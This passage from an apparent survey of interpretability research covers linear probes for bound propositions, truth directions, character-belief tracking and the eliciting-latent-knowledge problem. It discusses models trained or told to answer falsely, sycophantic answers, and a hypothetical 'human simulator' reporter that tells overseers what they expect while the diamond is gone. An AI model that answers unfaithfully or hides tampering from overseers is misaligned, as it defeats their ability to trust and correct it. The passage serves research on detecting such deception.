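Each test passage described where two people live, what they like to eat and what their jobs are, which makes six propositions. The researchers made the passages from a template, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite them as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. For comparison, they asked Tulu direct questions about each passage. The table shows how often all six propositions were correct. It also gives the overlap, which is the number of propositions in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number in either. An output with five propositions right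 and one wrong has an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

| Test | Decoder: all correct | Decoder: overlap | Model's answers: all correct | Model's answers: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
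| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decoder worked fairly well on stories and on Spanish, considering that its directions came only from template sentences, though the researchers used some stories and translations to set the thresholds for when a probe outputs nothing. Many of the errors in Spanish came from the food probe, which found the right pair of foods in only 58 percent of the passages.

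As a control, Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 binding dimensions with 50 random ones. The probes still found the right people, countries, foods and jobs in the template sentences, but the decoder never got all six propositions right, and its overlap with the correct list fell to 0.33. A decoder would get the same score if it found every concept but assigned every country, food and job to the same person, since three of its six propositions would be right and the two lists would contain nine different propositions in total.

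### When the model's answers are wrong

The lower rows of the table cover cases in which the model's answers no longer matched the text. In one test, the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before the passage. Because the instruction came first, it could have changed how the model represented everything after it, but the decoder's scores hardly moved. In another, they trained the model further to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish text. Its answers then had no overlap with the truth, while the decoder's overlap was still 0.68. However, the decoder rarely got the complete list right, and it did worse than before the extra training.

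Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully even when they answer unfaithfully. The tests show that the decoder wasn't just reading the answer the model was about to give. But the decoder recovers what the text says, whether or not the model believes it, so if the passage contained a lie about Greg, a perfect decoder would output the lie.

A test of gender bias used passages that stated the genders of two people with different jobs, sometimes against stereotype. Both the decoder and the model's answers were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, although the difference was smaller for the decoder. So bias seems to affect how the model links a gender to a person as well as how it answers afterwards. If the decoder reads the model's state correctly in these cases, the model sometimes links "male" to a person whom the text calls female. That would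 be a misrepresentation, and a state must be able to misrepresent to count as a belief. However, some of the errors may come from the decoder misreading the model.

### Keeping track of what a character believes

A character in a story can believe something the reader knows to be false. In an example from Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and the other predicted whether Noor believed it.

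Many heads carried information about what was true in the story. Decoding Noor's belief from most heads worked no better than chance, but decoding it from a group in the middle layers was more than 80 percent accurate.

Zhu and colleagues go too far in treating what is true in the story as the model's own belief. A reader of a novel can know what is in the murderer's pocket without believing that the murderer exists, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model takes Noor to be real. Noor's beliefs, the facts of the story and the model's beliefs about the world can all differ, and the probes concern only the first two. The same applies to the claims about Greg and Laura.

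The researchers also pushed the activations in the direction for "Noor believes it, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 percent in stories where the character was mistaken and fell from 95 to 85 percent in stories where the character was right. The share of scenarios in which it got both versions right rose from 31 to 58 percent, so the push did more than favor one answer. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the push mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for another, and that share rose only from 37 to 38 percent.

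*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) explains how a model finds such an answer. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. Someone asks Llama-3-70B what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the paper, the model has already marked each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Its activations at the word "coffee" hold the markers for "second character", "second object" and "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model finds the matching character and object markers and gets "second drink" from them. It then uses this marker to retrieve the word "coffee".

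They tested the last step with another story that had the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activations at the final token from this story into the model's run on the original one. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the model had already retrieved the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the copied activations represented "the first drink" and the model then looked up the first drink in the original story.

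This is unusually good evidence about what an internal state represents, because copying an answer from one story to the other could not have produced "beer". But the stories were very simple, and the researchers used only those the model answered correctly. The linked markers also don't include anything that obviously means "believes". They could equally record that Carla filled the cup with coffee, in which case belief would come in only when the model is asked about it.

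If the text says that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates another marker for that relation. A later lookup uses this marker to bring in information about Carla, so the model can answer that Bob knows what is in Carla's cup. Prakash and colleagues are less sure exactly what this lookup retrieves.

### Does the network join the parts?

When the decoder outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy), it may have built a proposition that the network never represented. One probe reads a name at one token, another reads a country at a different token, and the researchers' program combines the two. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes the general form of this worry, that a probe may have learned the task on its own. The same worry arose with the nonlinear Othello probes.

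A network can also make information readable by accident. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes how this could happen when the same attention head helps carry two features. The head may carry the first feature a little less strongly when the second is present. A probe could use this small, regular difference to detect the combination, even if the network does nothing with that combination.

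The binding interventions answer much of this objection. After the researchers swapped Alice's and Bob's tags, the model itself placed Alice in Bangkok, so it must use the tags to determine who lives where. The 50 binding dimensions are also better grounded than most probes, because Feng and colleagues chose them for their effect on the model's answers. But dimensions that work for interventions can still decode poorly. Another method found dimensions in which swapping the first two people's activations also swapped their countries, yet a decoder that used them scored an overlap of only 0.35 on the template sentences. The ordinary probe for the Mess3 process had the opposite problem, since it could read the belief but could not be used to change it.

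The interventions don't show when the model joins the parts. It may do so only when a question requires it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports tests of Llama-3.1-70B on texts about objects in seven boxes. Probing showed that the final token's residual stream did not hold the overall state of the boxes, so the model does not seem to keep a complete, up-to-date list there. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model may work this way because it processes a text before it receives a question, which makes it useful to leave information where it occurs, with markers for finding it later.

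The simplest reading of the evidence is that the model itself, and not only the decoder, explicitly represents the pairing of Greg with Italy, spread over two tokens. Matching tags link the tokens, much as word order links the separate words of a printed sentence, and changing the tags changes which claim the model acts on. The representation has reusable parts, and how they are paired affects what it means.

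Bound concepts still lack much of what a sentence has, at least as far as anyone has decoded them. The decoder never reads the relation between Greg and Italy. It outputs "LivesIn" because Italy is a country and the researchers' texts mention countries only as places where people live. If the model also linked Greg to Italy while reading "Greg has never lived in Italy", the decoder would output the same proposition. So even a working binding probe doesn't distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans".

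Sentences like "Ann helps Bob" pose another problem, because the measure that compares two tags gives the same result in either order. It could show that Ann and Bob belong together, but not who helps whom. This hardly matters for drinks, cups and people, because what each thing is determines its role. With two people, the model would also have to mark their roles, and Feng and colleagues leave decoding those roles to future work.

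The links also depend partly on word order. In one test, passages named Alice and Bob and then said "The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France." The decoder got both countries right 44 percent of the time. Choosing one of the two countries at random for each person would have succeeded 25 percent of the time, and matching the first name with the first country would never have succeeded, so the tags seem to reflect both meaning and order. Requiring the decoder to give each person a different country raised the score to 76 percent. With three people, comparing tags often failed to distinguish the second person from the third.

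As with the Othello board, the researchers could write down every possible claim in advance. Chalmers calls the method "far from open-ended" and suggests combining it with sparse autoencoders, which could supply millions of concepts for the binding probes to link. That would remove the fixed list of names and countries. The decoder would still need to identify the relation, the roles and the word "not", and to tell whether the model accepts the resulting claim or has only processed it.

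## Directions that separate true from false statements

A decoder that outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy) doesn't show whether the model represents that claim as true. Training might lead a model to mark claims as true or false because doing so can help it predict the text that follows. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network quickly memorized individual facts, and more slowly learned to separate true from false statements along a direction in its activation space. This separation improved its predictions because, after one false statement, more false statements were likely to follow.

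### A classifier that misread "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the activations of Meta's language model OPT-6.7b. Their 6,084 statements covered six topics, including animals, chemical elements and inventions. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about a single subject. It was right fairly often.

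In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier for a larger model, LLaMA-30b, and tested it on sentences containing "not". On scientific facts, classifiers trained on other topics were right 81 to 83 percent of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 percent of the time. About half of these negated sentences were true, and guessing would have scored about 50 percent. The researchers then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

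A score well below chance means the classifier found something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. It may have detected whether the things mentioned in a sentence belong together, as the earth and orbiting the sun do even when the sentence contains "not". The classifier failed the coherence standard regardless of what it detected.

### A direction that works on new topics

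In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a single direction that would separate true from false statements on any topic. They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using short, uncontroversial statements whose truth value the models very likely represented correctly.

To find where a model represents truth, Marks and Tegmark gave it two labeled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then copied in activations, one at a time, from a run in which the city was Toronto. If a copied activation made the model favor "TRUE", it carried information relevant to the verdict. This happened at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt the answer the model is about to give. Marks and Tegmark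 therefore looked for truth at the statement's full stop, where the model has processed the whole claim but not yet the request for a verdict.

Their preferred probe needs no training. Its direction is the difference, *θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻, between the average activation for true statements, *μ*⁺, and the average for false ones, *μ*⁻. They also tried ordinary trained linear probes. In the two larger models, every kind of probe they fitted to statements comparing the sizes of two numbers was more than 95 percent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

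The mixture of "larger" and "smaller" was important. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with those of a classifier that sees only a statement's wording. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the classifier got every one wrong, as we should expect from a rule such as "true if the first number is bigger". The probe for the 13-billion-weight model was right only 7 percent of the time on this test, so it seems to have learned something similar. The probe for the largest model was right 55 percent of the time.

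On other tests, wording can't explain the probes' success. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a wording classifier trained on statements about cities and their negations was right on 50 percent of negated statements about Spanish words. The probes were right on 96 percent of them in the 13-billion-weight model and 99 percent in the largest.

A probe could also be detecting how likely someone is to write a sentence. After "The city of Paris is in", a model gives "France" a high probability, so true affirmative sentences are usually likely. But after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still ranks "France" above every other country, even though that makes the sentence false. The table gives the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability in that model.

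| Kind of statement | Correlation between truth and probability |
|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 0.85 |
| A city is not in a country | −0.63 |
| A Spanish word means an English word | 0.95 |
| A Spanish word does not mean an English word | −0.89 |

A probe for probability should work on affirmative sentences and fail on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark built such a probe from nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. It was accurate on affirmative statements about Spanish words but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements about cities did well on both kinds of statement about Spanish words, so they were not simply measuring probability.

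### Two directions and a flip

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on negated sentences by proposing that truth affects activations along two directions. In simplified notation, a statement's activation is

*a* = *m* + *τg* + *τpf*.

Here *m* is the average activation for statements of that kind, *τ* is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and *p* is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it contains "not". The direction *g* separates true from false in the same way for affirmative and negated statements. The direction *f* also separates them, but the true and false sides swap when the statement is negated.

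Suppose *g* and *f* are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. A researcher trains a probe only on affirmative sentences. After subtracting *m*, the true ones lie at *g* + *f* and the false ones at −*g* − *f*, so the probe learns the direction *g* + *f*. It scores a sentence by taking the dot product of the sentence's activation with this direction. Since the dot product of *g* and *f* is zero, *g* contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the score of a true affirmative sentence and *f* contributes 2 × 2 = 4.

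| Sentence | Truth | Activation | Score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | *g* + *f* | 1 + 4 = 5 | true |
| Paris is in Japan | false | −*g* − *f* | −1 − 4 = −5 | false |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | *g* − *f* | 1 − 4 = −3 | false |
| Paris is not in France | false | −*g* + *f* | −1 + 4 = 3 | true |

The probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Yet the network in this example does represent truth consistently, because along *g* alone both true sentences score 1 and both false ones score −1. Training did not isolate *g* because *f* was longer and equally reliable in the training sentences.

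Training on both affirmative and negated sentences solves the problem. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds one direction that separates true from false affirmative sentences and another that does the same for negated ones. It adds them to get the general direction and subtracts them to get the direction that flips under negation. In the example, the two directions are *g* + *f* and *g* − *f*, so their sum is 2*g* and their difference is 2*f*.

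The approach works well on simple statements. *Truth is Universal* reports 94 percent accuracy for a classifier built on the two directions and finds the same structure in Gemma and LLaMA models. *Social Priors* (2026) applies the method to a newer model, Qwen3-32B, and finds that the general direction perfectly separates true from false statements within each group, affirmative and negated.

The sign of *f* is the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and it flips for both when "Japan" replaces "France". So *f* tracks whether the city and country are associated, or equivalently whether the sentence would be true without any "not". It might represent the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark had suggested models represent, or the probability of the text, which would show a similar pattern.

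The truth of the sentence depends on both whether the city and country match and whether the sentence contains "not". Multiplying the two gives the answer, just as multiplying a disc's owner by the current turn gives its color in Othello. A linear probe can't do that multiplication, so if one works on sentences with and without "not", the network must have combined the two before the probe read its activations. This is good evidence of coherence for negation, although networks can sometimes make such combinations readable by accident.

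### Where "not" takes effect

Most of these studies covered one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with about 2 to 9 billion weights each. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

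In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10 it scored close to 0 on the negated statements. In the middle layers it worked on both kinds.

The example with *g* and *f* explains this reversal. A probe trained on affirmative sentences gives a true negated sentence a score of |*g*|² − |*f*|², so its classification depends on which direction is longer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in activations each direction accounted for. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for *f* and 0.1 for *g*, so the probe should reverse the labels of negated sentences. At layer 12, both shares were about 0.33, and in later layers *g* dominated.

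The same difference determines the angle between the direction that separates true from false affirmative sentences and the one that does so for negated sentences. The two directions point away from each other if *f* is longer, are perpendicular if the lengths are equal, and point roughly the same way if *g* is longer. Marks and Tegmark had seen this sequence across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

Bürger and colleagues had also analyzed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions reflect a stage in the model's processing rather than a general fact about how models represent truth. The early layers are better described as registering that Paris and France match, and the later layers as taking account of the "not". Poulis and colleagues say that early probes mainly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, but a state that recorded only this could not separate "Paris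 is in France" from "Paris is in Japan". Someone who tested only affirmative sentences at layer 7 could easily have mistaken the match between Paris and France for a belief about the sentence.

### Harder statements and explicit questions

Poulis and colleagues also varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. One set contained statements that exactly two cities in a list were in a given country. With only two cities in the list, a model can check each one separately and doesn't need to count. Probes did well on these lists from the early or middle layers. With five cities, the signal appeared in later layers and was weaker. At layer 25, a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82 on new five-city lists, while a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57. The decline began with three-city lists.

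Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. The truth of "37 + 15 = 52" became readable much later than the truth of a statement about Paris. Probes trained on equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two, and a probe trained on equations with two scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

These results limit how far researchers can rely on truth probes, but they are weaker evidence about belief. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could judge the statements correctly. A model with 8 billion weights may be unable to work out "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" without writing down the steps. If so, there is no correct judgement for a probe to find, and the accuracy standard doesn't apply. The harder statements were also longer, which may itself have made them harder to probe.

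Adding a question to the prompt also changes the direction. In one comparison, Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts in the early and middle layers, the direction they found with the question was nearly perpendicular to the one without it. Probes trained on bare statements did much worse at some layers when the question was present. Differently worded questions gave similar directions.

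But questions also made some probes more general. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without a question, but averaged 0.96 on them with one. A question may help by giving the model the same task for equations and facts, which is to prepare a verdict. The probe could then be detecting the upcoming "yes" or "no" more than a standing assessment of the claim. Poulis and colleagues checked that the difference in the final token didn't explain the results, but this doesn't rule out a state that represents the planned answer.

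### One mark of truth or many

Uniformity requires one decoder to work across subjects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and descriptions of ethical behavior. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The result for fiction makes it harder to call the direction a mark of belief, because nobody should believe that events in a novel really happened.

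The same probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with an invented biography of a user who claimed expertise and favored a particular option. If the model switched to the user's option, they counted its answer as a lie. A probe trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.62 on these cases. A similar probe scored 0.74 on the model before its chat training. Probes also failed when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person.

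The sycophancy result may mean that the direction doesn't track what the model takes to be true in a conversation. Alternatively, the model may have revised its assessment, since a mathematics PhD's opinion is evidence about a mathematics question. In that case, the probe would be correct to score the new answer as true, and the answer should not have been labeled a "lie".

A probe trained on all the datasets performed well on every one, including the sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialized directions both exist. To separate them, they trained a probe on everything, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left, repeating this several times. The first direction they found was at least 85 percent accurate on every dataset. After removing the shared directions, they still found directions that worked for one kind of truth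 and performed close to chance on the rest.

A probe can work on every subject even if the model has no general mark of truth. Suppose a model marks truths about cities along a direction *u* and truths about numbers along a perpendicular direction *v*, each of length 1. A probe along *u* + *v* gives a true statement on either subject a score of 1, although the two marks are unrelated. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of this kind. Success on a subject that was not in the probe's training data, such as the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words, is better evidence of a shared mark.

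Other studies have found less uniformity. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained classifiers to detect errors in models' own answers and found that the classifiers generalized only between tasks requiring similar skills. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared directions for correct answers on three tests in five models with up to 8 billion weights and found that most were close to perpendicular.

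Probes with perpendicular directions can still classify statements similarly, because cosine similarity, the usual measure of angle, counts all dimensions equally, including those along which activations hardly vary. For example, the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −24/26, or −0.92. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, the second hardly affects either probe's score. Weighting each dimension by its variance gives a similarity of 99.75/100.25, or 0.995. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, this kind of weighted similarity accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 percent for cosine similarity. Angles alone are therefore weak evidence that models represent truth in many different ways.

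### Whether the mark affects the output

Marks and Tegmark tested whether LLaMA-2-13B uses a truth direction by changing its activations while it judged statements about Spanish words. The prompt contained labeled examples, and the model had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". They took a truth direction found in statements about cities, then added it for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They scored the effect from 0, meaning no change, to 1, meaning that the model treated false statements exactly as it normally treats true ones, or vice versa.

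| Probe that supplied the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary trained probe, cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first two probes classified the statements about equally well, but using their directions to change the model had very different effects. Training can tilt a probe away from the direction of truth to avoid interference from an overlapping feature. The probe then classifies statements more accurately but is less useful for changing the model, much as happened with the Mess3 probes.

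The last row is harder to interpret, because the direction for likely text changed the verdicts substantially even though it classifies some sets of statements worse than chance. Truth and probability almost coincide for affirmative statements about Spanish words, so pushing towards "likely" and pushing towards "true" may have much the same effect on this test. The interventions would be more convincing on negated statements, where the two pushes should have opposite effects.

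Ying and colleagues tested a different use of the directions in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Adding specialized directions raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. These small effects rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The results suggest that the direction that works best for reading truth across subjects may not be one the model uses to answer questions.

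So the evidence that the model uses these directions is strong only when it is labeling statements as true or false. Neither study tested whether changing a belief changes a practical choice, like the one in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example.

### What else a probe could be tracking

Marks and Tegmark ruled out probability as the whole explanation, but they acknowledge that uncontroversial statements like theirs can't be used to distinguish truth from being commonly believed or easy to verify.

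The questions in TruthfulQA concern popular misconceptions, so the common answer is wrong. They offer a partial test of whether a direction tracks truth or what people commonly say. Armstrong and colleagues found a direction from fifty school science questions and used it to choose among the answers in TruthfulQA. In three small models, this raised accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points over choosing the model's most probable answer. A direction found from fifty TruthfulQA questions raised it by 38 to 45 points. We would expect this gap if the science direction partly tracked what people commonly say. But correct answers in TruthfulQA may also share a cautious style, and a direction fitted to them could track that style instead of truth.

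Putting a premise before a statement can also shift a probe's output for that statement, according to a 2025 finding by Schouten, Bloem, Markov and Vossen that Poulis and colleagues cite. Whether this counts against the probe depends on the premise. If someone learns that a company has moved to Oslo, they should change their mind about where its headquarters are. But a reader can also follow what a premise implies without accepting it, and a probe whose output shifted in both cases would be tracking what is true according to the text. The direction's success with Frodo supports this interpretation, as does the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, in which the mark is useful because it helps predict what kind of statement will come next.

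*Not One Belief* (2026) applied a fixed probe to Qwen2.5-7B during dialogues and found that the probe's output followed the answer the model kept. This is consistent with the probe tracking belief, because people usually stick to answers they believe, but it would also happen if the probe detected only which answer the model was going to repeat.

A probe could also score well by detecting recall, meaning whether the model has retrieved something familiar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors that draw on associations a model has learned about a subject from errors that don't. Activations for the first kind largely overlapped with those for correct answers, so standard detectors missed these errors. The second kind was easy to detect. A probe that detects recall would therefore fail when a model confidently retrieves the wrong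 thing, which is when reading its beliefs would be most useful.

### Do activations reveal more than outputs?

Some researchers use probes to predict whether a model's own answers are correct, hoping the activations contain knowledge that the answers don't show. Armstrong and colleagues' results seem to support this. On school science questions, their direction separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probabilities the model gave the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 28.7 to 80.4 percent.

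However, the comparison gives the direction an advantage, because the researchers built it from fifty questions with marked answers, while the baseline used the model's probabilities without any examples. The direction could therefore reflect what the test counts as a good answer. It also failed to help with answers the models wrote themselves. When the researchers used it to choose among five attempts at each trivia question, 35.3 percent of the chosen answers were right, compared with 36.0 percent of the model's usual answers. At least one of the five attempts was right for 46.7 percent of the questions.

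Activations add much less when the baselines are fairer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of an answer's visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026) measured what activations add to a detector that already uses a model's outputs. On multiple-choice questions, adding them raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On another task, which depended on whether certain identifiers existed in a database, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004. These gains were statistically reliable, but the second task left little room for improvement. For the Qwen model, knowing only which identifier a response contained gave an AUROC of 0.98.

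Probes may also be measuring how hard a question is, which they could do without detecting the model's beliefs. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues used a model's activations while it processed a question to train probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. On standard tests, probes trained on a different model's activations predicted this about as well. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right.

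*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The paper argues that the activations may hold no further information about correctness, because correctness depends partly on the world and the model need not represent it. By contrast, something inside the model must encode whether it will refuse a question or make up an answer, since the model itself determines that.

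Activations sometimes contain more information than the output shows. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also describes a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge a proposed final position. The researchers designed the wrong positions so that they could not be identified from the proposed answer alone. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own preference between verdicts scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, and the researchers concluded that the model had no hidden verdict.

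## Searching for knowledge without labelled answers

Researchers train truth probes on statements they already know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France." But a probe would be most useful for revealing things people don't know, which nobody can label. For example, a network trained on medical records might represent a cause of some disease that no doctor has recognized. Doctors would label a statement describing that cause as false.

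*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its usual name. Latent knowledge is information that a system uses but doesn't reveal in its ordinary output, and eliciting it means training the system to report it.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. Part of this system, the predictor, uses the current camera footage to predict what the camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

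Some actions would lead to a video that looks perfect even though the diamond is gone. For example, a thief might put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict this video for the right reasons, the predictor has to take the screen into account, so something in its internal state should reflect the tampering. The owner can't see the tampering in the video but could ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

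To get an answer, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, an extra part of the network that takes the predictor's internal state and a question as input. Developers can train the reporter on simple cases, such as clumsy robberies, where people are sure what happened. They have to hope that it also answers correctly when people can't tell what happened.

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor's state represents about the diamond. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video. The two agree whenever people judge correctly, but when a screen hides an empty pedestal, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

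Errors in the labels would favor the simulator. If people label a stolen diamond as safe, the simulator reproduces their mistake and scores better than the translator. If the labels contain no errors, the two reporters score equally well, so the data don't favor either.

A human simulator could even be reading a real internal state. A language model trained on human writing may well learn to represent what people would think in a given situation, because that helps it predict what they will write. A decoder could read this state perfectly and still not show what the model itself believes.

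### Better labels and their limits

Developers could try to collect labels that separate the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool someone watching the video, and then record what really happened. A reporter that imitates the watcher would fail on these cases. But a reporter could imitate a watcher who checks for every trick a human might think of. That reporter would answer all the training questions correctly and fail only if the AI system used a trick that no human understands.

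AI assistants could help people label more cases by teaching them about more tricks, but the same objection would apply to the cases people still didn't understand. To remove it, people would have to learn everything the predictor has learned, and explaining that knowledge to them may take far more work than training a network to acquire it.

The alternative is to train the reporter to translate using something other than the labels. Developers might penalize complicated reporters, hoping that a translator is simpler than a human simulator. A human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, while a translator only needs a model of how the predictor represents each human concept. Whether the translator is simpler depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from ours.

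### When the concepts don't match

The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI system's model of the world onto a human's. This mapping can be easy. Suppose a person distinguishes between the diamond being in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad. The predictor doesn't use these categories, but it has a variable for what is at each point in space. A translator can search the points until it finds the diamond, then check which of the three places contains that point.

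Finding what a predictor knows about a diamond would be harder if the predictor represented only atoms and didn't mark any of them as part of a diamond. A predictor might also use higher-level concepts than ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that forecasts social change from principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs or desires. They worry most about mismatches between its concepts and ours that are too messy to describe as a difference in level. They also say they can't specify precisely what a correct translation into our concepts would be, or why we should expect one to exist.

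Othello-GPT's "mine" and "theirs" were a mild case of concept mismatch, because researchers could translate them into black and white with a simple formula and check the result against the true board. For a concept that people lack, researchers would have no such formula and nothing to check the result against.

A mismatch between the predictor's concepts and ours also undermines the penalty on complicated reporters. A model of human reasoning stays roughly the same size whatever the predictor is like, but the translation gets longer as the mismatch grows. At some point the human simulator becomes the simpler reporter, and the penalty then favors it.

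In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes why the main ideas could fail. Two of its counterexamples concern a predictor that stores a list of claims in an internal language, much like the sentences in Fodor's belief box. One proposal was to let the reporter see only a small fixed set of the predictor's activations. But in a predictor that stores claims in a list, a claim's location might depend on the order in which the predictor added claims to the list, so no fixed set would always contain the claim about the diamond.

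Another proposal was to penalize reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. But if the predictor stores its beliefs as a list of sentences, inserting "not" changes its state only slightly while reversing what a sentence means, so a reporter that translates correctly would often have to change its answer abruptly. A network with sentence-like beliefs could therefore be harder to read by these methods than one that represents the same facts as smoothly varying quantities.

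### Using consistency in place of labels

People can also notice when answers are inconsistent with each other, even if they can't check any single answer. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing such inconsistencies but suspected that a reporter could always give some set of false answers that passed the checks. If no such set existed, consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth.

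In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) nevertheless got useful results from a simple consistency requirement. If the answer to a question is "yes", it isn't "no", so the probabilities of the two answers should add up to one. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in a model's activations that meets this requirement.

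1. The researchers turn each question into a pair of prompts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be true, but the method never receives information about which.
2. They run the model on both prompts and save its activations.
3. They compute the average activation for all the "Yes" prompts and subtract it from each of them, and do the same for the "No" prompts. This is the normalization.
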